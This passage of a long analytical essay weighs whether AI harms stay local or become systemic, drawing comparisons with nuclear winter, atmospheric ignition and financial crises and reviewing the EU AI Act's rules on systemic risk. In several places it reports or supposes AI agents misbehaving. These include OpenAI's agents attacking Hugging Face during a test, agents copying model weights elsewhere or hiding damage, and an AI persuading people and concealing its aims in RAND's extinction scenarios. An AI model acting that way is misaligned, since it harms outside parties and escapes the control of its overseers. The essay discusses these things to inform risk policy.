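The first premise implies a testable prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that intensity of use matters more than the number of users.

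Newer figures are mixed. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census Bureau data in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years, or in about three and a half if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Either pace would be slower than predictions of sudden transformation imply, but much faster than electrification.

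McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Programming shows a similar gap between activity and results. In research that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

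These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on economic effects. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a firm can give an agent access to its email and files long before the agent makes the firm any money. How far harm spreads depends more on how many systems the agent can reach than on how much profit it brings.

Adoption is also the wrong measure for some dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A developer's own tests can also cause harm before anyone adopts the system. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay assumed that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. This is the most serious problem for the first premise, because the harm reached an outside company without any customer adopting anything.

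*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disputes the premise more broadly. It rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls can make AI safe even if its aims differ from those of its developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control depends partly on their forecast that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made to an earlier experiment. A better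 test would be to have AI try to talk a guard into opening a door.

### Small repaired failures and rare large ones

The fourth premise has held so far. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem, agrees that the recent incidents did no significant damage. How much this shows about the future depends on how likely and how severe rare, extreme harms are.

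Suppose that 20 incidents have happened, all small, and that the next one comes from the same distribution. The chance that it will be the largest yet is 1 in 21, or about 5%, whatever the distribution. The shape of the tail determines how much larger it might be. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a new record is at least k times as large as the old one is

k^(−α)

With α = 2, a fairly thin tail by the standards of disasters, a new record has a 1% chance of being at least ten times the old one. With α = 0.55, the value for nuclear accidents, that chance is 28%, and the chance of it being at least a hundred times as large is 8%. Both distributions could easily produce the same 20 small incidents. The nuclear figure is only an illustration, and AI incidents may have a quite different tail.

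The calculation also assumes that the next incident will resemble earlier ones. Reactors change little from year to year, but developers release more capable AI models every few months. Failures of older models may therefore be weak evidence of what a newer one could do, although the resulting fixes may still help.

In response to worries about failures that nobody has seen, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks that depend on how events turn out, such as war, from "speculative" ones that may truly be zero and that research could resolve. For example, early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, then ruled out a collision after further measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also class as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. They think governments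 should fund research to reduce the uncertainty and not impose heavy restrictions in the meantime.

People who expect AI harms to stay contained differ most here from "The Precautionary Principle" (2014), which would require near-certainty of safety before anyone took a suspected risk of ruin. The asteroid example supports both sides. Waiting was sensible because astronomers had years to measure its path and could do so without bringing it any closer. Tests of a dangerous AI model are different, since researchers have to build the model first, and the July test itself caused harm. Research on weaker models is safer, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in stronger ones.

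The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) concludes that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. The argument depends mostly on the third condition, because society can tolerate contained failures and learn from them. Its strength therefore depends on the evidence about whether AI harms spread and whether they can be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions can also do harm by depriving defenders of useful tools. In July, according to Information Age, safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, and it turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

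### Reversible steps with an irreversible sum

The argument so far has concerned single failures. Another objection to the case for containment is that many steps, each of which people could have reversed, might together leave society unable to recover.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her example scenario as a combination of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights, none of which would end civilisation alone.

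In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises to explain how systemic risk can build up gradually. Over decades, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so regulators saw no reason to intervene. Once reserves were low enough everywhere, one shock could spread through the whole system. She recommends stress tests, in which regulators calculate how banks would cope with a hypothetical shock, and thinks researchers should develop similar tests for society's dependence on AI.

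*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the related argument that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. Employers would replace workers, AI would produce much of what people read and watch, and officials would leave more decisions to software. Each change would follow from ordinary incentives. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If that need disappeared, they would have less reason to serve people.

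Reversible steps can add up to a change that is hard to reverse. Suppose a government department uses AI for more of its work each year and does not replace the 10% of experienced staff who leave. It could easily hire and train people to make up for any one year's departures. But after 20 years only about 12% of the original staff remain (0.9 to the power of 20), which may be too few to train anyone. The department could still switch off the software, but its work would stop.

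Vredenburgh also identifies a difficulty for precautionary rules. If a rule forbids any decision with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each AI system in a series adds 0.01%, then every system passes, yet the total risk from 101 of them exceeds 1%. The rule permits the systems when the decision maker assesses them one at a time but forbids them when they are assessed together, and it provides no basis for deciding which assessment is right.

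The 2014 paper partly avoids this problem by counting repeated exposures together. But its reasoning applies to actions that each carry some risk of ruin. In an accumulative case, a single step may carry none, because the danger comes only from the combination. A regulator would have to examine how much society depends on AI as a whole, which is much harder than testing a product.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit's group, describes feedback that makes harms worse but leaves out feedback that would slow them. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, debate it and organise against it, so he finds it implausible that they would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor think that accumulated harms such as inequality, lost trust and concentrated power could be very serious but are probably not existential. They also expect people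 to move into new work, much of it supervising AI.

The July 2026 attack gives Jedlička some support, since it led to pauses, an open letter and proposed laws within weeks. But a dramatic incident prompted that response, and a slow loss of skill or influence may never produce such an incident. Opposition also needs power to be effective, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are losing that power. Jedlička himself expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke conflict, which could be disruptive before the technology itself is.

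Neither side has much direct evidence, because the gradual disempowerment hypothesis makes few predictions for the next year or two. Repeated attempts to withdraw AI from important work would provide some evidence. If organisations could still do the work without AI at a reasonable cost, the steps they had taken towards relying on it would be reversible together as well as individually.

### What people can undo now

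At present, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, cancel a release and stop a training run. Most American firms do not yet report using AI, so they could manage without it. Much of the damage so far is recoverable in the way that an outage or a break-in is, with stolen data as the main exception. Future AI systems could change each of these conditions:

| What holds now | What would end it |
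|---|---|
| The strongest models run on their developers' machines | Agents that take their weights elsewhere and keep copies running |
| Developers recognise a failure within days or months | Damage that grows faster than that, or agents that hide it |
| Organisations can do important work without AI | Loss of the skills and staff needed to take the work back |
| Incidents do limited damage | Systems able to cause mass deaths or disable essential services |

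People disagree about how soon this might happen. The New Indian Express reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a slightly more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, but his warning is hard to dismiss because he has more inside knowledge than most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change, but they still advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently.

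Even the disaster that Amodei describes would not necessarily be ruin. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster "catastrophic" rather than "existential" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. People could rebuild the internet, at enormous cost, if they still controlled the power stations, factories and governments needed to do it.

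## Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter as a third comparison

Some writers compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons rather than with reactors or crops. Nobody intends a reactor accident, and engineered crops do not decide the balance of power between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments will see a rival's bid for AI dominance much as they would a bid for nuclear monopoly, and will threaten to sabotage it.

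Nuclear weapons are also a useful case for the 2014 test because their harm can be local or systemic, depending on how many explode. One bomb can destroy a city and leave the rest of the world physically intact, but bombing many cities might cut harvests on every continent, including in countries that took no part in the war.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Scientists developed the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues explained in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* that sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, where it lasts longer. As the soot spreads around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground. Temperatures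 and rainfall drop, crops grow poorly, and countries that export food may keep it for themselves.

The amount of soot that matters is a product of several uncertain numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that rises

If each of the five could be half or double its best estimate, the result could be anywhere from 1/32 of its best estimate to 32 times that estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the typical error is still a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power of √5).

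In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues modeled the later steps for six amounts of soot, measured in teragrams (1 Tg is a million tonnes). They added the soot to a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed. The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is a war of the United States and its allies against Russia that also reaches China. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

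| Soot | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

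With 5 Tg of soot, the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50% with 47 Tg and about 90% with 150 Tg. In the largest case, hunger threatens about 15 times as many people as the explosions kill.

These totals depend heavily on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that stores run out in the first year, that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing, and that people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. The figure for the smallest war, 255 million people in the 5 Tg case, depends more on the loss of trade than on soot. Without trade, about 5% of the world's 2010 population, or roughly 350 million people, would have lacked food even if there had been no war. The 5 Tg figure is lower because the animal feed makes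 up part of the shortage.

With perfect sharing between countries, no household waste and all feed crops going to people, there would be enough food for everyone even at 47 Tg. But no amount of sharing could make up for the losses at 150 Tg. Xia and colleagues leave out some adaptations that could save many lives, such as hardier crops and food from seaweed. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

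### How much soot would rise

The main dispute concerns the smallest of these wars, in which India and Pakistan each use fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Reisner and colleagues modelled it at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire in detail before modelling the effect on the climate. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), they found that about 4 million tons of carbon would enter the air, nearly as much as in the earlier work, but would not stay there. In their simulation, the cooling was slight and short-lived, mostly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

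Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds above a fire, which can push smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel and argued that their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed further study.

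*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. A separate modelling study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, supports that explanation. According to ZME Science, it found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but little or none if the fires were in suburbs. Each side could therefore be roughly right about the fires it modelled, and the cooling after a real war would depend on what the bombs hit.

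Forest fires provide a partial test. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and travelled around the world for months. This confirms that sunlight can lift smoke that high, but the fires put at most 0.02 Tg of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would.

Many climate studies provide no evidence about how much soot would rise into the stratosphere because they begin with it already there. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) puts 150 Tg of soot into two climate models, and in both the earth's surface cools by more than 8°C on average. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation that starts with 5 Tg from a war on the Ukrainian–Russian border.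 The northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, and the disruption lasts about six years. Agreement among such studies increases confidence only in what would happen after the soot reached the stratosphere.

### The official assessments

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, reviews the whole chain, from how cities burn to how people respond, without running its own models. It finds the greatest uncertainty at those two ends. Nobody has good data on the fuel in modern cities or the smoke that burning buildings produce, and the removal of soot by rain remains "a major unknown". Uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next.

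The Academies' committee criticised some common assumptions in earlier studies, including that countries would use their whole arsenals. It thought they would more likely use about half. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the largest war that Xia and colleagues studied, and its others have 400, 150 and one. It recommended that modelling groups run the same cases and compare results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also advised studying the range of possible outcomes and concentrating less on extreme ones. The committee's remit excluded radioactive fallout.

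Brian Toon, a co-author of Xia's study, spoke about these gaps in October 2026. The announcement of his lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from zero to everyone on earth, and that no US agency has set up the research the Academies recommended.

The United Nations has not published a broad study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. In December 2024 its General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to examine them, including the effects on the climate and the world economy. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, China voted in favour, and the United States abstained. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War*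 (2026) described its work as still under way in November. The UN disarmament office's web page, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report.

Even if Reisner and colleagues are right about soot, the harm might not stay local. Nick Ritchie, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, argues that harm from a "limited" exchange could spread through food prices, trade, finance and government. Reactor accidents also led to costs far from the site, though on a much smaller scale. Ritchie's claim is plausible, but it concerns human behaviour, which the Academies found especially hard to predict.

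### Whether nuclear war would be ruin

Nuclear winter would be systemic, but it probably would not be ruin in the sense of human extinction. Of the 6.7 billion people in Xia and colleagues' worst case, about 1.4 billion would still have food after two years. Even if only one in a thousand of them survived the following decade, more than a million people would remain.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether an AI system with the goal of killing everyone could do so through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that setting off all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave some people alive. People are too numerous and scattered, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.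 Michael Vermeer, who led the research, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The other two routes looked more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the earth uninhabitable. In each case the AI system would need four things:

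- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as factories or missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

Vermeer concludes that none of this could happen by accident, but he also thinks somebody could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He rejects a precautionary halt because people value AI's benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Neither reason would be enough under the 2014 rule, which holds that no benefit can outweigh ruin and that uncertainty favours waiting. Someone who accepts that rule could therefore use his findings to support a stricter policy than he recommends.

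The study could lead readers to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Its three researchers examined three routes and could have missed a fourth, and showing that a route is possible doesn't establish how likely anyone is to take it. They also left out the collapse of civilisation, which some people would count as ruin if survivors could never rebuild. Nobody knows how likely recovery would be after a large nuclear war.

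If nuclear war is not ruin, the non-naive precautionary principle leaves it to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and almost any such analysis would rule out a war that might kill billions. AI could likewise fall short of the strict standard for ruin and still be far too dangerous to use in some ways.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, before the first nuclear test, Edward Teller wondered whether a bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from each fusion might cause further fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned, which would certainly have been ruin. Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946), a report dated a year after the first test, sets out the calculation.

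The fire could sustain itself only if

energy gained from fusion / energy lost as radiation > 1

The threshold of 1 works like the one for R in an epidemic. Konopinski and his co-authors made assumptions that favoured ignition, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. They acknowledged that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and called for further work.

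Physicists could answer this question because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way everywhere. One inequality covered the feared mechanism wherever the bomb exploded, and they could set an upper limit on any quantity they had not measured. Such calculations can still go wrong. In 1954, the American test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute.

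AI has no real equivalent. The nearest is the reproduction number of a self-copying model, but this number depends on software, defenders and the model's abilities, all of which keep changing. Physical limits, such as the time needed to send a large file, can slow such a model but are not enough to prove that it would fail.

Some researchers have nevertheless asked for a comparable estimate for AI. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the wartime project, later recalled that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. In 2025, Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced system. Their estimates come from games in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. They measure present models and extrapolate to much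 stronger ones, whereas the 1946 report relied on known laws of physics.

### Five points of comparison with AI

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only a few companies can train the strongest AI models, but anybody with suitable hardware can run a model once it is released. If each holder of a dangerous technology independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.9% with nine holders and 63% with a thousand. Deterrence also works better against nine known governments than against anonymous users.

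In tests, AI agents have already copied AI models themselves, whereas people have to build every nuclear warhead. Each warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large industrial plants to make. A thief who steals a warhead leaves its owner with one fewer, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

Nuclear war normally requires somebody to order an attack, but this safeguard is limited because commanders may act on a false alarm. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. After a first strike, retaliation can spread the harm from one country to another. AI can cause harm without anyone ordering an attack, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The two dangers could combine if a government connected AI to its nuclear weapons. Richards, Agüera y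 Arcas and colleagues point out in the magazine *Noema* that a flawed system of limited intelligence would be enough to cause a disaster in that case.

Nuclear weapons become a systemic danger mainly because their soot adds up. A hundred bombs that each put 0.05 Tg into the stratosphere produce the 5 Tg of the smallest war in the table. There is no sharp threshold, but researchers can say which quantity matters. The 2014 paper's reservation about nuclear power "in large quantities" does not identify the relevant quantity. The number of AI models is a poor guide to danger by comparison. A million copies of a harmless chatbot may add little danger, while a model with an R above 1 could grow from one copy to a million. The danger depends on what the models can do, what they connect to and how many people rely on them.

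Governments can count warheads, though imperfectly. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, partly through treaties that let each side inspect what the other declared. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, but satellites can still watch missile silos. AI models are harder to track because they are files, and inspectors can't count the copies. They could instead count the specialised chips that run the models, much as they measure stocks of enriched uranium, but this would help much less with small models, which soon catch up in ability, than with the largest ones.

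### The extinction statement and its critics

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence compares the importance of these risks but doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so people could sign it without believing that AI would cause harm in the same way as nuclear weapons.

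Richards and colleagues object to that ranking. They argue that governments have limited money and attention, and that extinction by a rogue AI system is too unlikely to take priority over present harms such as surveillance and disinformation. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else no matter how improbable it is. The objection also applies to the 2014 paper's argument from infinite harm, but not to someone who thinks the probability is, say, 5%.

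They also expect "natural checkpoints" on the way to such a disaster. AI depends on people for chips, power stations and mines, so a system that killed everyone would also destroy its own support unless machines could run the whole economy. People would see that automation coming and could stop it. Vermeer's team independently identified a similar condition, that the AI would have to be able to keep going without people. This dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that extinction is imminent, but it provides less protection against a person who uses AI to cause mass deaths. The checkpoints also work only if people are willing to stop automating further when it is profitable to continue.

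Other critics say the comparison misleads because AI is a general-purpose technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, and Narayanan and Kapoor also group it with electricity. A government can give up warheads without losing anything that hospitals or schools need, but strict controls on AI would affect hospitals and schools. AI as a whole also lacks a single characteristic harm like that of a warhead.

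This objection is a convincing reason not to copy arms control wholesale, but it doesn't follow that AI's harms stay local. A technology with many good uses can still have a few that endanger everyone. Nuclear fission, for example, powers both reactors and bombs. Governments can treat the two differently partly because they can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use about 90%. AI has no comparable measure, and users can remove the safety training from a released model.

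## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is wider than the 2014 paper's idea of systemic ruin because it includes harm from which people could recover. But it is also narrower, since it covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

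### The legal test

The basic definitions are in *Article 3* of the Act. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. It has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of that kind. Systemic risk in the legal sense then has three elements:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
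2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer to the companies and people who use products built on it.

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. Taleb and his co-authors would class damage confined to one city as local.

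Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in Annex XIII. According to Recital 111, these include the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

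Researchers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model as

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the threshold. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51.

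### Duties, the Code of Practice and modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because somebody still has to maintain them and check that they work.

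Providers must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt providers from them.

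Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies must always assess under the Code:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They also have to look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess it, and the Code commits them not to proceed with the model until the risk is acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous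 AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

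Hardly any derivative models come close to this threshold. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model above on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a fifty-thousandth of the amount that would trigger the duties but may be enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as forward-looking. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still act against someone who made a model much more dangerous with little compute, but a compute threshold is poorly suited to finding such people.

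### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission.

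The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are not findings that a company has broken the law, in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets, one about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The accounts therefore differ on how many companies had to explain their safety measures.

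The Commission has also publicly mentioned its strongest power, which is to "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could do so in extreme cases, in reply to a journalist's question about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would work much better for a model on its developer's servers than for an open-weight one that people have already downloaded.

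### The Act beside the ruin test

The two tests differ on five points:

| | EU AI Act | Ruin-based test (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A model, including its reach | An action and the connected system it could damage |
| What triggers the rule | Capabilities near the frontier, or an equivalent impact | A suspected risk of systemic ruin |
| Whether harm must spread | It must be able to spread along the value chain | It must be able to reach the whole system, by propagation or correlated failure |
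| Whether harm must be irreversible | No | Yes |
| What follows | Assess, reduce and report the risk | Do not proceed until safety is nearly certain |

The Act and the 2014 test differ largely in how they treat probability. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a company can lower a risk to an acceptable level by making the harm less likely. The 2014 test treats ruin as an infinite loss, so making ruin less likely is not enough unless safety is near-certain. By the 2014 paper's classification, the Act is standard risk management, even where it deals with risks that could in principle be ruinous.

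The gap on irreversibility is smaller than it appears in the table. An appendix to the Code lists difficulty of reversal, speed and compounding effects among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. A company should therefore consider whether a harm is hard to reverse, but a reversible harm can still qualify as a systemic risk.

The definition's requirement that harm can spread along the value chain fits some AI harms better than others. A fault in a popular model spreads this way, reaching customers through the products built on it. A model that copied itself onto hijacked servers would affect people who had never bought anything from its developer or the developer's customers. Lawmakers evidently meant to include that danger, since Recital 110 mentions self-replication, but the definition's wording fits it less well.

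Both tests put a burden of proof on the developer. The Act requires a company whose model exceeds the threshold to prove that the model does not belong in the regulated class, while the 2014 test would require the company to prove that the model is safe.

### What the phrase means in finance

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act. The EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott described it in 2003 as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in its parts. In 2008 Schwarcz emphasised losses that pass along a chain of institutions or markets.

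Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare these definitions with the AI Act. From finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems they derive four criteria: the scale and scope of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let it cascade unpredictably. They then distinguish four levels at which AI could cause such harm:

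| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model | The same biased model influences hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Similar models fail together | Trading models make the same moves in a crisis |
| Model and platform | A platform amplifies a model's output | Grok producing sexualised images of people on X without their consent |
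| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Software for predicting crime repeats past bias in policing |

They mainly object to the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. In finance, they argue, the danger comes from how institutions interact, whereas the Act starts from the properties of a single model. A less capable model can do widespread harm if enough people depend on it.

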